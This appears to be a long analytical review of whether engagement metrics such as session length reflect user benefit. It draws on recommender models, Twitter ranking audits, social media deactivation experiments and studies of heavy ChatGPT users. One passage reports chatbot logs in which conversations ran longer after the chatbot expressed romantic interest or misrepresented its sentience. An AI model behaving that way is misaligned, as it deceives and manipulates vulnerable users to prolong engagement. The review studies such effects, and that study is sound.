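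Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths doesn't help either, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. For items with a value of 4, utility is 14 when q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, but only 2 when the two are swapped. No amount of extra data on session length would tell these two kinds of content apart. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) is named after this kind of difficulty, in which the goal depends on a mental state that analysts have to work out from behaviour.

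Behaviour other than session length can give some warning. Suppose v is 2 and q is 0.8. As p rises, a user whose outside option is worth 1.5 quits when p reaches about 0.63, while a user whose outside option is worth 0.5 stays until about 0.94. The platform would see its number of users fall and their sessions get longer, and the users who remained would be those with the least to do elsewhere. Real data also show differences between users that don't appear in session length. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok users, sorted participants into three groups by how addicted they seemed. Mean session length was between 7.9 and 8.6 minutes in every group, but the two more addicted groups came back every four to five hours and the least addicted group every nine hours.

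Surveys after each session help more. In the model, utility eventually rises with session length if span exceeds moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness is greater, so a survey could separate the two kinds of content with a value of 4. But longer sessions aren't necessarily a good target just because utility rises with session length. With the shorter countdown, utility rises with session length at every p below 0.8, even though each increase in p makes Ines worse off. A team therefore also has to compare average satisfaction before and after the change.

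### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal failure. One is a change of regime, and the other is model insufficiency, in which someone has learned too simple a version of the true relationship. The funnier videos involve both. One smooth formula covers every session up to 13.6 items, but the team mistakenly treats its first stretch as a straight line, which is model insufficiency. The regime changes past 13.6 items, when Ines stops visiting and a different rule applies.

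A team could end up with an insufficient model by extrapolating from real engagement data. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that people returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions above a 5-minute threshold than after shorter ones, and about 2.7 hours sooner at a 20-minute threshold. A team might assume from this that even longer sessions would bring people back sooner still. But the comparison uses the median return time for all sessions above a threshold, so a few three-hour sessions would hardly affect it, even if people took longer to return after them.

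Some evidence supports the earlier example of a regime change at bedtime, when the next video starts to displace sleep. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly students, to rate their regret on a seven-point scale after social media sessions over a week. After adjusting for session length, regret was about 0.3 points higher between midnight and 10 a.m. than during the rest of the day, with a wide uncertainty range from almost no difference to nearly 0.6 points. In the model's terms, W has gone up, so an item worth watching at eight in the evening may not be worth watching at one in the morning.

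The measurement itself can also become inaccurate outside its usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An engagement log may instead overstate engagement in very long sessions, because a growing share of the recorded minutes could come from people who have fallen asleep.

A team is more likely to catch model insufficiency than a change of regime, because a curve that is about to turn may already be bending within the data. Data from before a change of regime may contain no sign of it. For example, a team can learn very little from ten thousand sessions that ended by 11 p.m. about how another half hour would affect someone who has to get up at six.

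### Where the model departs from real users

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Real feeds usually put their strongest candidates first, so value may fall as a session goes on. The researchers reply that the difference is small if a session uses up only a tiny part of the catalogue. That seems fair for a huge catalogue, but it doesn't cover a feed that adapts during the session. If the feed adapts within ten minutes to what Ines can't resist, p rises while she watches, and her unwanted phase lasts longer than the formula predicts.

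People also change what they are doing partway through a session. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds for a week and used a language model to classify 34,313 screenshots. When participants opened a social media app to communicate, they ended up doing something else more than 60 percent of the time. They regretted sessions that departed from their intention slightly more than other sessions, and they were most likely to regret viewing recommended content and comments. A single value of p for a whole app would average over two quite different activities, messaging friends and viewing a feed.

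The basic model also assumes that interest ends suddenly at a random moment, but this simplification matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues work out a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then stays until a cut-off point and leaves at the first opportunity afterwards, and moreishness still prolongs the session beyond that point.

The assumption of foresight keeps utility from falling below zero. Suppose only moreishness has risen, to 0.9, but Ines believes it is 0.8. She opens the app because she expects a utility of 1, but on average she watches 14 items and ends up with a utility of −4. As long as she keeps making this mistake, she won't go cold turkey, and the platform can keep lengthening her sessions even though this makes her worse off.

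People do seem to make this mistake, but only partly. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults in which participants could limit their own future screen time. The limits reduced use substantially, so participants must have had some idea that they would overuse their phones. Other evidence from the experiment suggested that they were still partly unaware of the problem and paid too little attention to how use forms habits. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That figure depends on the paper's model of behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with users who foresee everything.

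### Tempting items and users who push back

So far Ines has watched whatever came next, but Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a page of recommendations. A wider choice makes it easier to find something good but gives the impulsive self more chances to take over. If each of five thumbnails has a 20 percent chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximize session length therefore tends to show too many. They also found a case in which it shows too few, because a user with more options can become choosier about when to stay.

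Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, shift attention from how long people stay to what they pick. (This appears to be the model that the paper on travel recommendations credited to Anwar and Hardt.) Each option has some enrichment, meaning what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score:

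score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Here is an illustration with λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Celebrity clip | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Studying | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the user would otherwise scroll in another app, recommending the documentary fails because the user scrolls anyway and gets an enrichment of 1. The user would choose the science show over scrolling and get 5, but would also choose the celebrity clip over scrolling and get 0. Recommending the science show and the clip together is as bad as recommending the clip alone. If the user would otherwise study, all three videos do harm, so the platform should recommend nothing.

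Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the user's likely alternatives. In their simulations of 1,000 users, this strategy beat recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were worse than what was on it, because it kept people from leaving. So whether holding people's attention helps them depends on what they would have done instead, which session logs don't record.

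The paper's test on film ratings from the website MovieLens is weaker evidence than it may seem. The ratings were real, but the data didn't show which films people had been offered, so the authors simulated those offers. They then fitted their model to the results and treated the fitted values as the truth when comparing strategies.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how users can change what an algorithm recommends by refusing items. A user's forward-looking self chooses whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Suppose tempting items hold a user for ten minutes and better ones for four. An algorithm that maximizes minutes will keep recommending the tempting items unless the user refuses them more than 60 percent of the time. Each refusal gives up whatever small reward the item offered, so refusing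 is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user may prolong conversations while delaying progress. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations in its logs continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50 percent longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and such messages may be more common in conversations that already absorb the user.

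Other models also let platforms and creators respond. In *Addictive Platforms* (2022), companies can make a service more addictive but lower in quality. When attention is scarce, more competition can push them to do this, because each is trying to take users' time from the others. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) adds creators who adapt to the ranking, and finds conditions under which optimizing for engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations would.

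### What people regret

In the model, unwanted time is how long people stay minus how long they wanted to stay. If the model is roughly right, regret should correlate more strongly with unwanted time than with total session length. Ahmed and colleagues come closest to testing this. Across 1,445 sessions, regret correlated at 0.20 with session length and at 0.48 with how far people felt they had overrun their intentions. When the analysis included both, the coefficient for length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the one for overrunning hardly changed.

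This result fits the model, but participants reported the overrun after the session, in the same survey as their regret. Someone who felt bad about a session might have concluded that it had gone on too long. Asking people beforehand how long they meant to stay would be a stricter test.

The study also provides little evidence about extreme lengths. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes and three quarters were shorter than about five, although the longest ran to 149. The analysis also fitted straight lines, which can't detect a point where benefit stops rising and starts to fall. Findings from other studies differ on how much length matters even in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues found that it was a significant predictor of regret. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Lukoff and colleagues on 86,402 sessions of app use, in which length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic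 a session felt. None of these studies lengthened anyone's sessions, so they can't show what would happen if a platform did.

### Which self should judge

Regret is a reflective judgment, so evidence about regret can't settle whether reflective judgment should decide what is good for a person. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it should, and give no value to what people enjoy on impulse. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024), an economic model of addiction, raises the question of whether the satisfaction of giving in to temptation should count towards a person's wellbeing.

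Counting passing pleasure as a benefit can reverse the model's conclusions. Suppose each item in Ines's unwanted phase gives her some passing pleasure, worth 0.4. If that counts, each of those items leaves her worse off by 0.6 instead of 1, and with the shorter countdown she breaks even at about 13 items instead of 10. If the pleasure is worth more than 1, making the app more moreish never hurts her. But the model requires only that an item keeps her using the app, and people can feel pulled towards something they don't much enjoy.

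*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical essay, favours what users want on reflection. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, who desires the drug but also desires not to act on that desire. On this view, a recommender that follows only behaviour cannot distinguish the desires users endorse from those they don't. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, are wary of others deciding what is good for users, because people have different preferences as well as making mistakes. They suggest that algorithms could help each person reach a settled view of their own.

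People can also be wrong about their app use when they reflect on it. On Sunday morning Ines may feel guilty about any evening she spent on videos, including one that did her good after a hard week. Measures of sleep or mood don't depend on her opinion of the app, so they could show whether the guilt was deserved.

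## Do the heaviest users benefit most?

A few heavy users can account for most of the time spent on a product. Suppose 90 people use an app for 10 minutes a day and 10 people use it for 200. The 10 heavy users account for 2,000 of the 2,900 daily minutes, or 69 percent. The mean is 29 minutes per person, which isn't typical of either group.

Suppose a new version raises use by 10 percent among the ten and cuts it by 10 percent among everyone else. The ten add 200 minutes and the ninety lose 90, so total time rises by almost 4 percent, about ten times the gain in the Pinterest test, even though nine in ten users use the app less. The total would still rise slightly even if the ninety cut their use by 22 percent.

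### Three possible curves

Whether the new version helps people depends on how benefit changes with use, especially at the highest levels. The table shows three possibilities, in arbitrary units. The curve in which benefit eventually falls uses the earlier formula for the benefit of a long session, applied to minutes per day.

| Benefit of t minutes a day | Each light user, before | Each heavy user, before | All 100 users, before | All 100 users, after | Change |
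|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: t | 10 | 200 | 2,900 | 3,010 | +4% |
| Flat after an hour: t up to 60, then 60 | 10 | 60 | 1,500 | 1,410 | −6% |
| Turning down: t − t²/200 | 9.5 | 0 | 855 | 554 | −35% |

Total time is a good guide to benefit only if the curve is a straight line. If benefit levels off after an hour, heavy users still gain more than light users, but their extra minutes add nothing. If the curve turns down, the new version leaves each heavy user at −22, worse off than someone who never opened the app. As with short sessions, the curves would be hard to distinguish using data on the ninety light users. A correlation across all users may not help either, because when benefit rises and then falls, the two halves of the curve can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

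Large studies of screen use and gaming have found different relationships between use and wellbeing. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2017) analysed questionnaires from 120,115 English adolescents and found that wellbeing rose with use up to a point and then fell. On weekdays, it peaked at somewhat under two hours a day for video games or smartphones, but at more than four hours for computers. The declines beyond those points were small, and the adolescents estimated their own screen time.

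*Time Spent Playing Video Games Is Unlikely to Impact Well-Being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) used better data on playing time. It combined six weeks of publishers' records for 38,935 players of seven games with three surveys of the players, and found little or no evidence that playing time affected their wellbeing. This suggests that playing more makes little difference to the average player's wellbeing. It is weaker evidence about the heaviest players, because an average effect close to zero can include harm to a few of them.

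Some very heavy players seem to be fine. In *Intense Video Gaming Is Not Essentially Problematic* (2017), Király, Tóth and colleagues surveyed 5,222 online gamers. Playing time had only a weak association with psychiatric symptoms. Problematic gaming, which includes losing control over play and neglecting other parts of life, had a much stronger one. The researchers recruited through gaming websites, so the sample probably included few people who had quit because gaming was hurting them.

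### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is the most detailed study of heavy chatbot users. The researchers ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to bring out more emotional use than text. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, so the results may not apply to people who type.

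"Power users" were people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. After qualifying, they stayed in the group for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of voice mode users. For the closest analysis, the researchers kept only power users who held more than 80 percent of their conversations in English. That left about 6,000 people, whom they followed over three months.

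A language model checked the transcripts for 25 kinds of cue, such as a lonely user, a request for support or a pet name from the chatbot. No human read the conversations. Every kind of cue appeared more often in power users' conversations than in the comparison group's, and some, including pet names, appeared more than twice as often.

The survey showed smaller differences. It drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison group. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on mobile devices, so it may have missed many of the people who talked to ChatGPT most.

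Emotional use was very unevenly spread among the 6,000 power users. For most cues, the majority of users triggered them in very few conversations, often less than 1 percent. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each cue, by how often it appeared, so that top tenth is not necessarily the people who used ChatGPT most. The result shows that a minority of heavy users account for much of the emotional use, but it doesn't show that the heaviest users were the most emotional. It also suggests that most heavy users were talking to ChatGPT about fairly ordinary things.

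### Ranking people by time

The same paper does rank participants by time spent in its four-week trial, which required 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Most used it for little longer than that, but a few used it far more. Participants in the top deciles for total time socialized less at the end than at the start, and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. The correlation between time and the change in socializing was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

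That is some evidence against a line that keeps rising. It can't tell a steady decline from a curve that bends near the top, because each tenth contains only about 98 people. The participants also decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the reasons for their heavy use may explain the result. (The trial assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effects of either.)

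Phang and colleagues urge researchers to study the most engaged users separately, because averaging over the whole platform can hide an effect on a small group. Suppose a new version lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation among the heaviest tenth of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations. An A/B test with the usual settings (5 percent significance and 80 percent power) would need about 6,300 people in each arm to detect that. A test on the heaviest tenth alone would need about 63 in each arm, which is roughly how many a random sample of 630 users per arm would contain.

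The team would have to pick the heaviest tenth of users by their use before the test. If it used minutes recorded during the test, the new version could change who counted as heavy, and the heavy users in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

### Signs of crisis and reliance

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI also estimated what percentage of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer converted these percentages, listed below, into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

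| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

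OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February but gave no new percentages. If the earlier percentages still held, they would amount to at least 630,000 users for psychosis or mania and 1.35 million for each of the others. They may not, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

Errors also matter a great deal when cases are this rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.05 percent of users had a given problem, and a classifier caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 0.15 percent of users, and two thirds of them would be false alarms. The true share could also be higher than the estimate if the classifier misses many cases.

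These estimates don't show whether the people they count are heavy users. Someone who mentions a suicide plan in a five-minute visit counts the same as someone who talks about one for hours every night. A team that looked for people in crisis by ranking accounts by minutes of use would miss the brief visitor.

Few figures have been published on how concentrated chatbot use is. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teenagers put their average use at under 15 minutes a day and the share who use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch at under 2 percent. How much those long sessions add to the average depends on how often they happen. If 2 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add 3.6 minutes to the daily average, about a quarter of a 15-minute mean, but only about seven seconds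 if they did so once a month.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, but that growth could come from nearly everyone using it a little more or from some people using it much more.

### The dispute over addiction

If the heaviest users were addicted, the time they spend would be poor evidence of benefit. Some psychiatrists find the comparison with addiction useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) point out that chatbots are always available, respond at once and offer approval without the friction of human relationships. They suggest that growing use may resemble tolerance, the need for larger doses of a drug over time. They also accept that many people benefit from talking to chatbots, and that lonely or unwell people may be more likely to seek them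 out.

Others think there isn't yet enough evidence for the addiction label. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning in daily life, and that research on chatbots hasn't provided it. Applying the label prematurely could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

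Copying the criteria for drug addiction creates a particular problem for work tools. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day, thinks about it often and would be annoyed to lose it might score high on some of these items, but the same programmer might score high for a laptop too. The items about lost control and harm better distinguish addiction from a busy job.

Yan (2026) reached much the same conclusion about the evidence in a later review of 51 peer-reviewed publications on chatbot use and dependence, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*. Of these publications, 22 were empirical studies of how people's use relates to their traits, experiences or outcomes. Six of these studies offered moderate evidence about what leads to what, and none offered strong evidence. Most were surveys taken at a single point in time, which linked higher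 dependence scores to loneliness, depression and lower wellbeing but couldn't show which came first.

Yan also found that scales with similar names measure different things: loss of control, handing over mental work, or emotional closeness. A student who drafts every essay with ChatGPT and a widower who says goodnight to it could both be classed as "dependent". Yan reserves that word for people whose control is impaired or whose lives suffer, and doesn't treat attachment as an illness. Yan selected and coded all the studies alone and kept incomplete search records, so the review may have missed relevant studies. Readers can check Yan's criticism of the scales more easily than the review's count of the evidence, because they can compare the scales' questions themselves.

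Whether people form true attachments to chatbots is a separate dispute. Yan describes scholarship holding that chatbots can imitate some functions of a close relationship but can't supply mutual obligation or sacrifice. Even so, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes users' anger and sense of loss after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and likens these reactions to withdrawal. The reactions show that the feature mattered to those users, but they are weak evidence of addiction, because people also grieve when they lose things that were good for them.

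*Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. But a product can harm its heaviest users whether or not they are addicted. Someone who loses an hour of sleep every night to an app is worse off even if they could stop tomorrow. The critics are right that time spent can't identify addiction by itself, and for the same reason it can't show that heavy users are doing well. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that people who spend similar amounts of time with AI companions may be using them for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

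### Who is in the tail

Regressional failure affects rankings of users as well as videos, because some people at the top are there partly by luck. The "power users" in Phang and colleagues' study qualified through a single exceptional day, when they had probably talked more than usual. Suppose that usual use varies as much between people as one person's use varies from day to day, and that both follow bell curves. Then, by the formula for noisy scores, people who qualify on a given day are on average only half as far above the norm in their usual use as they were on that day.

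Luck of this kind may also have affected the trends over time. For most power users with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. If people tend to qualify as power users during an unusually emotional stretch, some of the decline would be a return to their usual level, so it is weak evidence that emotional use fades by itself.

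Other heavy users may have passed the point where more use helps them. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer who began talking to a chatbot about her marriage. At first her mood improved and she felt understood. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she slept too little and withdrew from other people. She came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. Her symptoms faded over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot.

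Her case is a change of regime if lost sleep and isolation contributed to her illness, but one case can't establish that they did. She was also caring for a sick child and facing a return to a demanding job. Her treatment changed several things at once, so her recovery doesn't show how much the chatbot mattered.

A third group uses the product heavily because they need help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. These figures don't measure time spent, but they make it likely that distress leads some people to use chatbots often.

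The heaviest users can have low wellbeing and still benefit a lot. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for three hours a day and rates her life at 5 out of 10, but would rate it at 4 without the chatbot. Her neighbour uses the same chatbot for ten minutes a day and would rate his life at 7 with or without it. A chart of wellbeing against minutes of use would slope downwards, even though the chatbot helped only her. If a team interpreted that slope as evidence of harm and capped her use, her rating might fall back to 4.

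## Does raising engagement raise user benefit?

Getting people to spend more time on a product may not benefit them, even though people who already spend longer on it may well benefit more. The benefit may cause the extra time, or something else may cause both. This kind of causal failure can affect an average user after a small change, even if the platform records every minute correctly.

### Three places to intervene

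Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal structures that differ in where someone intervenes. In the diagrams below, each arrow runs from cause to effect.

With a shared cause, the diagram is *benefit ← interest → minutes*. Suppose a user's minutes and benefit each equal their interest in a subject plus some luck, and that interest and the two kinds of luck are independent and each have variance 1. Minutes and benefit then have a correlation of 0.5. If the platform fills every feed with its user's favourite subject, and this raises everyone's interest to the same high level, average minutes and average benefit both go up. But the remaining differences in minutes come only from luck, such as who had a long train ride, so the correlation drops to zero and the team can no longer use minutes to find out who benefits more. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students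 in test-taking generally, which makes their scores on two different tests less closely related.

Benefit can affect visits through an intermediary, as in *benefit → remembering the app → visits*. Suppose 50 of 100 users got something useful from their last visit, remember the app and open it four times the next week, while the other 50 open it once. That makes 250 visits. If a daily notification gets everyone to open the app four times, visits rise by 60 percent to 400, and we can no longer tell from them who found the app useful. We also can't tell from the old data whether the 150 extra visits benefited anyone, because the users in those data came back without being prompted.

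In metric manipulation, the platform sets the metric directly, regardless of what normally causes it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades without changing what they learned. Autoplay similarly adds minutes by starting the next video unless the user stops it, and infinite scroll adds them by loading more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page, where they might have decided to leave. Unlike a false grade, though, the extra minutes take up the user's time. If autoplay adds 20 minutes to Ines's Saturday night viewing, she loses 20 minutes of sleep or whatever else she would have done, so manipulating this metric can lower benefit as well as make the metric less informative.

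Autoplay can also help users. Someone with dough on their hands, following a recipe video in six short parts, may be glad that the next part starts by itself. So we can't tell from a feature's name alone whether it raises engagement by helping users or in some other way.

Better recommendations can increase the time people spend in an app, because people stay for things they are glad to see. They can also reduce it by shortening the search. Suppose Ines browses for ten minutes before choosing a 90-minute film, and a better list lets her find the same film in two. Her time in the app falls from 100 minutes to 92, and she is better off because she spends eight fewer minutes searching.

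### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

Twitter's own randomized tests showed that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether the ranking also chose posts that people wanted to see. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting several kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger for at least two minutes, so an angry reply would count as much as a grateful one.

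In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the participant's political out-group.

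The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed expressed more anger than about 68 percent of tweets in the chronological one. On the same assumption, users would prefer seeing the average ranked tweet to seeing only about 52 percent of chronological tweets, or 43 percent for political tweets.

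The ranking also raised partisanship and out-group hostility by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They also felt happier, by 0.12, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since a platform that tests for retention should favour posts that bring people back in a good mood. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the data didn't support.

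These results suggest causal failure for political tweets, where the ranking chose posts that people said they wanted less, though people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The audit didn't measure how long people stayed on Twitter, so it can't show which tweets produced the extra minutes in Twitter's own tests.

Each person rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. But the participants didn't spend a month using one feed or the other. They were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent in the survey), and more of them were Democrats. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

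Reactions to single tweets may not last. Milli and colleagues cite the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect on users' general hostility towards the other side up to three months later. But neither study could measure how a ranking changes what people write. If people learn that angry posts get shown, they may write more of them, and both the ranked and chronological feeds will then contain more anger.

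### Paying people to leave

Taking a product away from people is a more direct way to find out what it does for them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, run before the 2020 US election. All participants used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about deactivation, so the six-week group was less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

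Before and after, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state.

| Result of deactivation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in use of the app, per day | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in use of all phone apps, per day | −9 minutes | Close to zero |
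| Change in emotional state (standard deviations) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Where a median user would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

People felt slightly better without the apps. The average effect on happiness, depression and anxiety is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of the effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes the project tested.

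In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), wellbeing also rose when people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They reported spending much of the freed time offline. The 2020 experiment tracked the phones of just over a quarter of its participants and found that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. It therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. Replacing Instagram with time spent with friends might have a different effect.

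The effects of leaving did not differ significantly between people above and below the median level of use, although the study was less able to detect differences between groups than an overall effect. If each minute of use did a fixed amount of harm, the heaviest users should have gained the most, since they gave up the most minutes. The results don't support that pattern. Women aged 18 to 24 had the largest gain from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

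Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects without using the random assignment, as most social media research does. These estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A product team that compares its heavy and light users could make the same error without knowing whether its estimate was too high or too low.

### Evidence that use and personalization help

The payments in the 2020 experiment are a sign that people value these products. An economist might measure what Facebook is worth to someone by the price they demand for giving it up. Only people willing to leave for $25 a week could take part, so the sample excludes anyone who would have demanded more. Less than 1 percent of the people invited completed the study.

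That price could reflect benefits that questions about happiness, depression and anxiety don't measure, such as news of a distant cousin or a place to sell a bicycle. It could also reflect habit. People who don't foresee that they will feel slightly better without an app will ask for too much money to leave it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so a small improvement in mood doesn't prove that the participants were better off overall.

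Personalization can benefit people in a more specific way, by saving them the trouble of searching. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment at Netflix, includes a measure called mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the viewer plays the first title on a list, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. If a better algorithm moves the title someone would have chosen anyway from fourth place to first, the score rises from 0.25 to 1 and the viewer has less to scroll through.

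To test whether people rely more on recommendations when these improve, the researchers count only the first play of each session, which is more likely to be a deliberate choice. Later plays may just be the next episode of a series, whatever the quality of the recommendations. The researchers record whether the first play came from a recommendation, a search, a saved list or a series already in progress.

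Even so, an algorithm can produce a higher rank by putting something tempting at the top, and the other outcomes (hours viewed, plays, active days and distinct titles) measure use. Asking viewers the next day whether they were glad they had watched would give stronger evidence of consumer gains. The Twitter audit surveyed people directly about their preferences, and its small positive result for the feed as a whole is some evidence that engagement-based ranking can help people find what they want.

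### Slowing the scroll

If autoplay and infinite scroll keep people watching after they want to stop, interrupting them should help. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) tested a reminder, modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram, that covered the screen after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. Users could dismiss it and carry on. Switching from Instagram's videos to its messages counted as a break in scrolling, so someone who scrolled for ten minutes, answered a friend and scrolled for another ten would not see the reminder.

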